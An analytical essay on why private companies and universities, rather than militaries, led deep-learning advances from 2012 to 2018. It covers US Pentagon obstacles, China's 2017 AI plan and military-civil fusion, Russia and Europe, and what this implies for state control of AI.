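After 2017, cost became a better explanation for why US military programmes were not ahead. The computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. An organisation that had missed the early years, when training was cheap, therefore had to spend more and more to catch up.

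### Data

The military had plenty of data, including millions of hours of video, but most of it was useless for training at first because nobody had labelled it. Internet companies, by contrast, had customers who labelled data for free by tagging friends in photographs and clicking on search results.

Much of Maven's drone video was secret, so the project could not pay people online to sort it, as the makers of ImageNet had done with their pictures. A large group of military analysts and engineers cleaned the data, work that Cukor described as "inherently governmental". The Department of Defense also hired a data-labelling company whose tools ran on both classified and unclassified networks. Outside Maven, offices often kept their data to themselves, and privacy and classification rules made sharing even harder.

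A shortage of labels matters less to an organisation that is content to follow others' research. JASON recommended a standard technique called transfer learning to the Pentagon, which could use networks already in the public domain. Engineers take a network that somebody else has trained on ImageNet and freeze its early layers, which detect edges, textures and simple shapes. They then retrain only the last few layers on a small set of their own pictures. This works because pictures of trucks and cats share many of the same edges and textures.

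With transfer learning, the military did not have to build its own ImageNet, and the Pentagon had less reason to develop image recognition from scratch because most of what it needed was free.

### Staff

In 2015, a few months after announcing a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon, Uber hired 39 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center to work on driverless cars. The centre had built off-road robot vehicles for DARPA and the Army. Newspapers reported that Uber offered much higher salaries and large bonuses.

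The centre's staff worked for a university, but the Pentagon still lost people who knew how to do the work it paid for. Since the military did much of its research through universities and contractors, a company could weaken a military programme without hiring anyone from the military.

The people Uber hired away did not give it a lasting lead, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020 after years of heavy losses. They were mostly robotics experts, and none was close to inventing the transformer. Their departure shows how easily a rich company could empty a laboratory, but it doesn't explain who made the advances in deep learning.

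Gofman and Jin, cited by Ahmed and Wahed, found that large firms hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That is only about 12 a year, but each professor would also have trained students. Experience mattered more than numbers in this field. Researchers did not fully understand why deep learning worked, so much of the skill could not be learned from textbooks and came from practice and from working with people who already had it.

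The government could not match what leading AI labs paid. Most federal employees could earn no more than $161,900 in 2017. DeepMind's staff costs in 2016 averaged about $345,000 per person, and OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year. The Defense Science Board thought that the military could train its own specialists but would struggle to keep them. It suggested retention bonuses, exchanges with companies, and better use of reservists who already worked in the industry.

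Security rules shrank the pool of candidates further. Work with classified data generally requires US citizenship, and around two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related subjects at American universities came from abroad, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many researchers also wanted to publish, and Google and DeepMind let them, while paying far more than a university would.

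### Purchasing and secrecy rules

The Pentagon's purchasing system developed around buying ships and aircraft. Officials set requirements, a contractor builds the product, testers check it against the requirements, and the armed forces use it for decades. Machine learning does not fit this sequence. JASON pointed out that most AI models need retraining at least occasionally, so the version that testers approved may be out of date within months. The Defense Science Board saw another problem with software that keeps learning in use, because its behaviour depends on all the data it has processed since the test.

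Officials had ways around the normal process. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon set up a special organisation to counter homemade bombs, and developers and soldiers worked on new equipment together instead of in turn. The Defense Innovation Board, another advisory committee, recommended wider use of existing waivers and exemptions (Department of Defense, 2017). Cukor said "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," and Maven did roughly what the board recommended. It had rapid purchasing powers for about 36 months and worked in 90-day sprints.

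Maven's speed suggests that the purchasing rules were less of an obstacle when a deputy secretary wanted something done. The rules also applied mainly to equipment, and DARPA could give a university a research grant without going through the process for buying weapons. Slow purchasing therefore helps explain why the military was late to use deep learning, but not why it didn't invent more of it.

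Secrecy probably did more harm to research. Academics and companies posted their methods and often their code, so other groups could find mistakes and build on the results within weeks. A classified team could read and use this work, so it would not necessarily fall far behind, but it could not ask outsiders to check its own. To get ahead, it would have to rely mainly on its own efforts while competing with thousands of people who were helping one another.

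### Could a secret programme have been ahead?

Intelligence agencies have been ahead of academics before. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people might be able to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. To send a message m, in the form of a number smaller than n, the sender calculates

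c = mⁿ mod n

which means the remainder after dividing mⁿ by n. Anyone can do this, but undoing it requires p and q, and no known method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer if they are large enough. Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method for agreeing on a key in 1974.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented a close relative of Cocks's method that now protects much of the internet's traffic. GCHQ did not disclose Cocks's work until 1997. By the mid-1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was also keeping secret a powerful way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, which academics published only around 1990.

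These cases show that a large agency can keep an important idea secret for years. But they involved very few people and hardly any equipment. Cocks is said to have worked out his method in one evening. Cryptography was also the agencies' speciality, and they employed many of the best people in the field, whereas few leading deep learning researchers had ever worked for such an agency.

An AI idea could have stayed hidden in the same way. A handful of people with eight graphics processors could have discovered something like the transformer in 2016 and told nobody. Building systems well ahead of Google's at several tasks would have required far more people and should have left traces.

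A secret military lead in AI would probably have shown in where researchers worked. In 2017 the best-known people in deep learning were working openly at universities and companies and still publishing, and no group of them had disappeared into government. An agency could have trained its own mathematicians from published papers, but they would have lacked the practical experience for which Google and DeepMind paid researchers so much. Large programmes can stay secret, as the US Air Force showed by flying the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed. But the engineers who built it already worked for a defence company, so no one saw them leave other jobs for secret work.

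Gaps in published research can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Nothing similar happened in AI, where the number of papers was rising quickly and the Army let the makers of Libratus publish their methods. This is weaker evidence against a secret lead than it seems, because an agency with one might leave outside researchers alone to avoid drawing attention, as GCHQ did with Diffie and Hellman.

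We can learn almost nothing from chip purchases about whether a secret laboratory existed in 2017. Nvidia sold about $1.9 billion worth of data-centre products in the year to January 2018 and did not publish a list of customers. A few thousand processors would have been plenty for such a laboratory at the time, and nobody outside Nvidia would have noticed the order.

Leaks provide a rare direct look at classified AI. The documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA in 2013 included slides about SKYNET, a program that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for couriers who worked for terrorist groups. The agency had data that no company could match, but it analysed them with random forests, an ordinary method that a Berkeley statistician had published in 2001. One of the program's highest-scoring suspects was a well-known Al Jazeera journalist. However, the slides date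 from 2012 and show only one program.

The military's purchases are the most useful evidence on whether it was ahead. As deputy secretary, Work was the second most senior official in the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA. His memo told Maven's team to bring together the existing AI projects across defence intelligence, including any that used deep learning. The team then spent 2017 labelling data, ordering processors and looking for companies that could supply algorithms. This effort would have been strange if another part of the department already had better image recognition. The Pentagon was still buying from companies in July 2025, when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

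Agencies hide things from one another, so the purchases aren't conclusive. JASON's findings aren't conclusive either, because all its briefings were unclassified and none covered systems in development.

How much the missing traces should count depends on how likely a real lead would have been to leave some. In terms of odds:

odds of a secret lead after looking = odds before × P(no traces if there was a lead) / P(no traces if there was none)

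If someone initially gives a broad military lead a 10% chance, her odds are 1 to 9. If she thinks such a lead would have stayed this well hidden only one time in ten, and that there would certainly be no traces if there were no lead, her odds fall to 1 to 90, or about 1%. If she also gives a 10% chance to a narrow lead, such as one clever algorithm or an unusually good system for recognising speech on bad phone lines, that chance falls only to about 9%, because a narrow lead might have stayed hidden nine times in ten. These starting figures are invented, but other reasonable ones also lower the chance of a broad lead much more than that of a narrow one.

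A broad secret lead in 2017 is therefore very unlikely, but a narrow one is quite possible, especially in work on intercepted calls and messages, where the agencies had the data and a strong reason to try.

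## Did the pattern hold outside the United States?

Six of the 11 main advances of 2012 to 2018 came from outside the United States. Researchers in Canada made AlexNet and generative adversarial networks, and built the poker program DeepStack with colleagues in Prague. DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero in London. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing developed ResNet. The Pentagon's budgets and pay scales therefore explain only part of what happened.

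All six came from either an American ally or a laboratory that an American company owned. China and Russia are a harder test of Allen and Chan's claim, because their governments have more control over companies and universities.

### China's plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in the same month as the Belfer Center study. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry's annual output of 150 billion yuan (about $22.5 billion) in 2020 and a trillion yuan in 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a study for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, cites an estimate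 of 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years.

One of the State Council's principles was that the market should dominate. Companies would choose the technical approach and take the lead on product standards, while the government would plan, support and regulate rather than do the work itself. The council claimed that China already led in speech and image recognition, but admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

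Officials were partly reacting to private research. Two professors who advised on the plan described AlphaGo's success as a "Sputnik moment" for the Chinese government, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Washington in 1957. China's technology giants, too, had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets, according to Triolo and Goodrich (2018) in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. Baidu's chief executive had been calling for a national "China Brain" project since 2015. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, suggests that later government programmes may partly reflect this lobbying.

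The government then gave the same companies official roles. In March 2017 it put Baidu in charge of a national deep learning laboratory, with two universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its partners. In November the science ministry chose four companies to lead national AI platforms: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

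Ding warned against seeing all this as a single programme run from the top. Fifteen government offices shared responsibility for the plan, and ministries were competing for control of AI policy. Local governments had their own plans. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council acted.

Public money does not seem to have made China's large companies strong. Ding reports that state investment funds had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups, while Alibaba alone promised $15 billion for research and development in October 2017, with AI as a priority. Both sums cover more than AI research, so the comparison is rough. Censorship may have helped the companies more than state money did, because blocking Google and Facebook left hundreds of millions of users, and their data, to Chinese firms.

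### Chinese and American papers

*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), part of an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University, counts papers by type of institution using Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The table combines the report's figures for 2017 with government counts from the same data in Quartz's *China’s government AI research has risen 400% since 2007*. The company row is an estimate from the report's published ratios, and the government percentages are also calculated.

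| Authors' institutions, 2017 | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | About 14,000 (92%) | About 9,000 (81%) | About 16,000 (88%) |
| Government | 957 (6%) | 670 (6%) | 1,481 (8%) |
| Companies | About 250 (2%) | About 1,200 (11%) | About 500 (3%) |

Government institutions had almost the same share of papers in China as in the United States, and a slightly larger share in Europe. But American companies published nearly twice as many papers as American government institutions, while Chinese companies published about a quarter as many as Chinese government institutions.

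Chinese government papers had grown fivefold since 2007, from 188, so the state's own laboratories were becoming more active, but universities still accounted for more than nine papers in ten. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) shows the same order for 2018: outside universities, government institutions published the most papers in China and Europe, and companies published the most in the United States.

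The order was the same in 2019, but the shares were much larger. According to the AI Index (2021), government institutions contributed to 15.6% of peer-reviewed AI papers in China and 17.2% in the European Union, and companies contributed to 19.2% in the United States. The government share in China is unlikely to have more than doubled in two years, so most of the increase probably comes from a change in how the index counted.

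Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may also have done more research than they published, since they earned their money from products. American research also had more influence. Shoham and colleagues found that papers by American authors received 83% more citations than the world average in 2016.

### What "private" and "academic" mean in China

The state owns nearly all of China's leading research universities. Many American universities are public too, but China's higher education law puts a Communist Party committee in charge of each public university, with the president working under it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which hosted two of the four government projects in Baum's survey, is even harder to classify because it trains graduate students like a university and invests in companies such as the chip designer Cambricon.

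More than 90% of Chinese AI papers in 2017 had an author at a state institution if state universities are included, but the government share falls to 6% when those universities are counted as academic.

It is also unclear how private China's technology companies were. Ding reports that more than 35 of them, including Baidu, had set up Party committees in the previous few years to check that the business followed the Party's aims. Regulators were discussing government stakes of about 1% in large internet companies, which would give officials a board seat. But foreign companies held large stakes in some of these firms, with Naspers of South Africa owning a third of Tencent and Yahoo owning 15% of Alibaba. A Party committee gives officials a way to influence a company, but its existence does not show that they chose what the engineers worked on.

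The ImageNet contest illustrates the difficulty. A police laboratory, the Third Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, won the main image classification event in 2016 with an error of 2.99%, compared with ResNet's 3.57% the year before. A government laboratory then had the world's best result on the field's best-known test, but it had combined several existing networks, mostly designs from Google and Microsoft. The 2017 winner, a Beijing start-up called Momenta working with the University of Oxford, introduced a new design.

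Government researchers in China could therefore reach the frontier on a particular test, but the methods came from elsewhere. Ding similarly thought that Chinese AI researchers in general could quickly reproduce the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world, but produced less fundamental work than the Americans. ResNet doesn't fit that view well, because it was fundamental work with little American about it except the company that employed its researchers.

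### Military-civil fusion

The plan also called for "military-civil fusion", a national strategy for sharing research and technology among the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence firms, private companies and universities. The strategy was meant to strengthen the armed forces with civilian technology and to put military technology to civilian use. A Party commission under Xi Jinping had directed it since early 2017.

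Kania searched Chinese official documents, technical journals and news reports for cases. In 2014 iFlytek received a licence to do business with the PLA, and it was apparently working with the army on speech recognition. The Ministry of State Security, which handles counterintelligence, and an army command on the North Korean border both used machine translation software from a company called YaTrans. These arrangements resemble Project Maven, in which the Pentagon adapted commercial image recognition.

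Other cases have no close American equivalent. The PLA recorded and analysed training exercises with cameras from Hikvision, which belonged to a research institute of the state defence company China Electronics Technology Group. Li Deyi, a major general in the PLA, also chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and had a post at Tsinghua University. His research on driverless cars could be classed as academic or military, depending on which employer was counted.

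China Electronics Technology Group also did its own research. Working with Tsinghua and a private company, it flew a swarm of 67 small drones in November 2016 and one of 119 in June 2017, a record according to Chinese reports. This was perhaps the closest to the frontier of the Chinese military work that was public in 2017. Kania cautioned that nobody could judge how advanced such systems were without more technical detail.

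Fusion often fell short of the strategy. The PLA preferred to buy from traditional defence firms, while private companies had trouble meeting military standards and some were reluctant to cooperate. Ding found many ambitious statements from Chinese generals but little material evidence that the armed forces had put AI to use. Both studies relied on public sources, which are a better guide to the PLA's goals than to its capabilities.

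China's strategy of military-civil fusion, like the Pentagon's purchases, is some evidence that companies were ahead of the military. Kania wrote that innovation in AI had moved to the private sector, and that China's leaders wanted fusion so that the PLA could use the results.

### Who builds China's leading models now

Companies still build China's leading models in 2026. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund that paid for its research. Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI and Zhipu are younger companies whose founders came from Tsinghua University. Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

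A state-backed institute took the lead for a time. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government support, announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had, though WuDao 2.0 used only some of them for any given word. Few people outside research used it. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, had also helped found the company Zhipu, and companies soon took over building China's largest models.

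The Chinese state now contributes more money than it did in 2017. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). That March, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

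In return, the government limits what companies may release. Since August 2023, any generative AI service for the Chinese public has had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is not supposed to answer. These rules exempt systems that a company or university develops but does not offer to the public, so they restrict products much more than research.

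Controls on hardware affect research more directly. American export rules already keep the best Nvidia chips out of China. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The state wanted to build up Chinese chip makers, but it probably slowed the AI companies it was subsidising, because a laboratory loses time when it has to switch to less suitable processors.

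### Russia

Russia is the clearest case of a country where the state and its defence firms took the lead. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Russia's Foundation for Advanced Research Projects, which the government created in 2012 along the lines of DARPA, paid for military robotics. The arms maker Kalashnikov announced in July 2017 that it had built a gun module that used neural networks to identify targets.

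Neither militaries nor governments influenced AI research outside the United States. Russia's best-known ground robot of the period, the armed Uran-9, depended on remote control, and a Russian defence institute reported in 2018 that operators had repeatedly lost contact with the robot during trials in Syria. Russia may have kept better systems secret, but the Uran-9's problems suggest that its forces were struggling with much more basic problems than those in frontier AI research.

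The Russian work that AI researchers adopted came mostly from a company. In 2017 the search firm Yandex released CatBoost, a still widely used program that makes predictions from tables of data by combining many small decision trees. It had far more users abroad than anything from the Russian defence industry, though it was not deep learning or one of the main advances. When the government drew up a national AI strategy in 2019, it gave much of the work to Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank.

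Russia is weak evidence that state leadership causes poor results, because it had much less money than the United States or China and many of its best computer scientists had emigrated. It might not have done much better if it had left AI entirely to private companies.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

In countries allied with the United States, researchers usually trained with public money, published their work at universities, and then joined American companies. At Oxford, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman built VGG, a deep network that came second in the 2014 ImageNet classification contest and that many researchers later built on. In their paper, they thanked the European Research Council for a grant and Nvidia for processors. DeepMind, which Google already owned, bought their start-up, Vision Factory, within weeks of the paper appearing.

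Canada's experience was similar, even after its early support for neural networks had succeeded. In March 2017 the federal government promised C$125 million for AI institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. That July DeepMind opened a laboratory in Edmonton, its first outside Britain. Three University of Alberta professors ran it, including Michael Bowling, who had led the work on DeepStack. The professors kept their university posts, but Google owned the laboratory and closed it in 2023.

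Continental Europe had more government research than the United States, and government's share of research was higher there than in China. Much of this probably comes from national research organisations such as France's CNRS and Inria, which employ scientists directly and which a database may count as government. Inria staff also led the development of scikit-learn, a free collection of machine learning programs that first appeared in 2010 and that most AI researchers have used. It made existing methods easy to use rather than introducing a new one, but it shows that a government laboratory can matter to the field without working for the military.

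Europe lacked large companies that would pay for the next stage. In April 2018 the European Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion in North America. The Commission promised €1.5 billion for research from 2018 to 2020. This was a substantial sum for universities, but it was spread over too many countries and projects to replace a lab like DeepMind.

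### A claim about employers

Allen and Chan's sentence about advances is fairly accurate outside the United States if it is only about employers. No government laboratory in China, Russia or Europe made any of the 11 main advances. The best counterexample is the Chinese police institute's ImageNet win, but it relied on designs from companies.

The sentence is much less accurate if it is taken to mean that researchers were independent of the state. In the United States, Britain and Canada, a university or company could usually choose its own research and turn down military work. In China, a professor might be a general, and a company might have a Party committee and be owned by a state defence firm. Chinese companies often chose their own direction in AI, and often took it before their government did, but they had its permission. "The private sector and academia" describes well who did the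 work in most of the world, but it describes people whom the government could not readily instruct only in the United States and its allies.

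## What did private leadership imply for the power of the state?

The claim that companies and universities led AI research matters mainly because people conclude from it that the state cannot direct AI as the US government directed nuclear weapons in the 1940s, when it set the goal, paid for the work and kept the results. They reason that the state is neither the main customer of these companies and universities nor the main employer of researchers.

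The first two steps were largely true of the leading American companies in 2017. Google's work on Project Maven was reportedly worth at least $9 million, in a year when its parent company, Alphabet, took in $111 billion. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have made almost no difference to Google's finances. University researchers were more vulnerable to government pressure, because many relied on government grants.

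But the conclusion also rests on the seldom-stated assumption that a government can direct only those it employs or buys from. Even the atomic bomb doesn't fit this argument well. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, and Union Carbide ran one of the plants that enriched the uranium. In a table of performers like the one for AI's main advances, companies and universities would get most of the credit for the bomb. The government controlled the project because it was the only funder and the only customer, and had wartime powers over materials and publication.

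### Four earlier technologies

Allen and Chan drew lessons for AI policy by comparing AI with four technologies that had already changed national security: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They proposed three goals for AI policy: preserving US technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. These goals are also a reasonable way to judge the US government's record on the older technologies.

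The US government controlled nuclear technology more tightly than any other. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb, and made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone thought of it. A 1954 law first allowed companies to own reactors, but only with a licence. This control had mixed results. The US monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949, partly because of Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Nuclear power now supplies about a fifth of American electricity. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been narrow escapes, and nine countries now have the bomb.

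Aircraft began as a private project. The Wright brothers paid for their experiments with the profits of their bicycle business, and the Army bought its first plane from them in 1909. The government later became the industry's chief customer as well as its regulator. In 1917 it pushed manufacturers to share their patents so they could build planes for the war. From 1926 it licensed pilots and certified aircraft. In 1934 Congress forced aircraft makers to separate from airlines, which split the group William Boeing founded into three companies.

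Aerospace was probably the most successful of the four cases on leadership and commercial use. Limiting its military uses was much harder. In 1899 several governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but in the First World War they bombed one another's cities. Allen and Chan expected militaries to find AI as irresistible as they had found aircraft. They also noted that Britain let Rolls-Royce sell its Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and that a copy of the engine powered the MiG-15 fighters that attacked American and British forces in Korea.

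The internet started with Pentagon money, but the government had more trouble controlling it than it had controlling aircraft. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones to which the government would hold spare keys. Hardly anyone wanted it, a researcher found a flaw in it, and officials abandoned it within a few years. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, then relaxed most of those rules in 2000. American companies came to dominate the internet, so the United States did very well on leadership and commercial use, but it did badly on risk. In May 2017, two months before Allen and Chan published their study, the WannaCry worm disabled more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, using a technique stolen from the NSA.

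The US government gave up one use of biotechnology altogether when President Nixon ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Most countries later joined a treaty banning such weapons. Allen and Chan explained that biological weapons were becoming cheaper and simpler, so the United States had more to lose from their spread than it could gain by building them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for civilian genetic engineering. The rules bound only researchers who took federal money, but most companies chose to follow them too.

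States controlled aircraft more easily than the internet, although aircraft had the most private origins of the four technologies and the internet had some of the least. Four cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that other things mattered more than who invented the technology. A nuclear weapon needs rare material and a large factory, and a military aircraft needs a customer with a defence budget, but anyone with a computer can copy software.

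AI looked difficult to Allen and Chan for similar reasons. They thought it could be a worst case because it might combine the most troublesome features of the earlier technologies:

- It could be very destructive, at least by making weapons and espionage much more effective.
- Research at the frontier was expensive, but copying a finished program cost almost nothing.
- New methods required rare talent, but applying a published method often did not.
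- Military and civilian developers wanted the same people and used much the same hardware.
- An outsider would struggle to tell a hostile project from a commercial one.

Only the fourth feature has much to do with companies leading the research. The others would be just as troublesome if a government laboratory had invented deep learning and its code had leaked. Allen and Chan's comparison therefore supports a warning about AI's properties better than it supports the argument that states will have weak control over AI because private companies developed it.

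Since 2017, the largest training runs have become much more expensive. Frontier developers now need huge numbers of processors and a lot of electricity, which are easier for a government to find and restrict than a few researchers with eight graphics processors. In this respect, training a frontier model has become slightly more like enriching uranium. But a trained model is still easy to copy, so a government that wants to limit its spread has to act before anyone publishes or steals the weights.

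### Regulators instead of drivers

A second, more modest inference is that governments may act mainly "as regulators of private-sector AGI R&D rather than as drivers". Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested this, having found no large government AGI projects in 2020. They also took the absence of such projects as a sign that no government was then pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage.

This is a reasonable reading of who ran the projects, but a government can also drive research by funding it. Two of the four largest projects active in 2020, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, had government funding, and several smaller ones had grants from military agencies. The distinction between regulator and driver fits DeepMind and OpenAI much better than it fits the university projects.

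Regulating these projects may also be harder than it sounds. The 72 projects active in 2020 were in 37 countries, and 20 of the projects were multinational, including six that worked in both China and the United States. About half published their code, which nobody can reliably recall once others have downloaded it. But most projects were in the United States or allied countries, and the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. If a few governments agreed on rules for the biggest developers, they could therefore cover most of the people involved, even if they missed some hobbyists.

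Regulators also tend to know less about a project than its funders do. A DARPA manager sees the plans and intermediate results of a project the agency funds, while a regulator sees what the law requires the company to report. In 2017, no US law required an AI company to report that it had trained a powerful model, so a government that regulates AI research instead of driving it may learn about such a model later than everyone else.

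### How quickly would military AI spread?

A state's power can mean its power over companies at home or its power relative to other states. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) is mainly about the second. Horowitz limited his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do particular tasks, because he thought those were most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades.

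Horowitz thought AI was more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a missile. If companies keep improving dual-use methods such as image recognition for their civilian customers, many militaries can adopt them, and a country that adopts them early will not stay ahead for long. He compared this to competition over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, when no single country could keep the technology to itself. The gap between the United States and China could narrow, as could the gap between both and smaller powers.

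His reasoning came from his theory of how military innovations spread. According to the theory, their spread depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Equipment with a commercial basis is usually cheaper and easier to obtain. Reorganisation is hard for everyone, and sometimes hardest for the leading military, because its senior officers have done well under the existing system. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but first saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare.

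Horowitz gave two conditions under which AI would spread more slowly. The most important military uses might not be dual-use, so rivals could not derive them from commercial products. Or the computing needed for AI might become so expensive that only the richest companies and countries could afford it. In either case, early adopters would have a bigger advantage, and countries that failed to adapt would lose more.

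Some evidence supports each side of his argument. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, a language model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, to gather and process military intelligence. This is the kind of rapid spread he expected, although Reuters could not establish how capable the resulting system was. Some of what Maven relied on spreads less easily. Another country could use the same published image recognition methods, but it did not have the secret drone video or the analysts who had labelled it. Training costs also rose steeply after 2017, which moved frontier development closer to his second condition, although using a model that somebody else has trained and released is still cheap.

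Private leadership probably made it harder for the US military to keep a lead in AI methods, but not necessarily in finished weapons. The American government could still have gained power over American companies, for instance by restricting their exports, even while losing its lead over China.

### The state as customer

Aircraft makers show that a private industry may depend too heavily on one customer to risk offending it. Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, are a closer comparison for AI. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented them in 1958 and 1959. The armed forces and the space programme bought nearly all of the first chips, for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, because almost nobody else could afford them. According to the economist John Tilton, the government bought all US output in 1962 but only 37%, by value, in 1968.

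In the early 1960s, the government could therefore set the standard for chips by rejecting those that failed too often. It lost much of this influence within a decade because ordinary customers began buying chips, not because of who had invented the chip. AI companies had ordinary customers from the start. Google could use better image recognition in its own products before the military had seen it.

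The federal government's share of funding for all American research and development also fell, from 65% in 1960 to 24% in 2016, according to *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021). The government's influence over the research it funds depends partly on the agency. The National Science Foundation lets researchers run their own projects, and its managers have little freedom to overrule the experts who assess applications. DARPA's managers, by contrast, help set the technical direction and check progress against milestones.

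Private funding weakens the state by limiting its rights to technical data, and on this point the argument from origin is right. Under US defence contracts, these rights depend on who paid to develop the product. If the government paid for everything, it can use and disclose the data without restriction. If the company paid, the government can generally use the data only internally. If both paid, the government can use the data for government purposes, which can include giving them to another contractor. A company that develops an AI system with its own money and then sells it to the Pentagon can therefore keep much more control than a traditional weapons maker could.

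Still, the US government could cost Google far more than a $9 million contract. Alphabet earned 47% of its 2017 revenue in the United States, under laws the government could change. A threat to change them would not be very credible in an ordinary dispute, because carrying it out would also hurt millions of American users and investors. But that limit on the government's power is political, and it would have applied equally if Google had developed its technology with federal grants.

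### Powers that do not depend on inventing anything

A state can tax a company, license its products, ban certain uses of them, take over its property in an emergency or cut off its supplies. The US Food and Drug Administration invents very few medicines, yet no company can sell a new one in the United States without its approval. The government's ability to use similar powers over AI companies depends on laws, courts and its willingness to accept the consequences.

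Fischer and colleagues reviewed ten powers that the US government already had in 2021 and might use on AI for national security reasons. They ranked the powers from most to least likely to be used, based on their own judgement and advice from experts.

| Power | What the government can do | Judgement in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Pay for projects and award grants | In use; more likely |
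| Foreign investment limits | Stop foreigners buying into US companies | In use; more likely |
| Export controls | Restrict the transfer of technology abroad | In use; more likely |
| Visa vetting | Refuse some foreign students and workers | In limited use; more plausible |
| Wider visa routes | Admit more foreign researchers | Major reform unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Stop inventors disclosing what is in a patent application | Possibly in isolated use; wide use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
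| Screening before publication | Invite researchers to submit papers for review | Unlikely unless security concerns rise sharply |
| Defense Production Act | Require companies to supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely unless security concerns rise sharply |
| Antitrust law | Fine, restrict or break up dominant companies | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" rule | Classify a whole field's information from the start | Very unlikely unless security concerns rise sharply |

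Two of the three powers at the top of the table mainly let the government decide which foreigners can get American technology or own American companies. The third, research funding, lets it choose what people build, but works best on those who need the money. The powers that would give the government the most control over a rich company are near the bottom.

Fischer and colleagues explained that many of these tools date from the Cold War and don't fit AI well. A company that dislikes a rule can sue, or threaten to move abroad. The leading countries in AI and chips trade with one another far more than the United States did with the Soviet Union, so restrictions cost more. AI researchers also publish quickly and work across borders. A secrecy order, for example, applies only to patent applications, and the researchers may have put the method online by the time an official reads the application.

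A company's threat to move abroad is probably weaker than it sounds. A company can easily change its legal address, but it would have to persuade its researchers to leave California, and it would still want American customers. Some American export rules also apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. A university researcher can move abroad more easily than a company with billions of dollars' worth of data centres.

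A more serious problem is that badly designed export controls can harm the country that imposes them by driving away the people whose work they are meant to protect. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warned that restricting who can work on AI, and what Americans can discuss with foreigners, would make American laboratories less attractive to researchers from other countries. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants.

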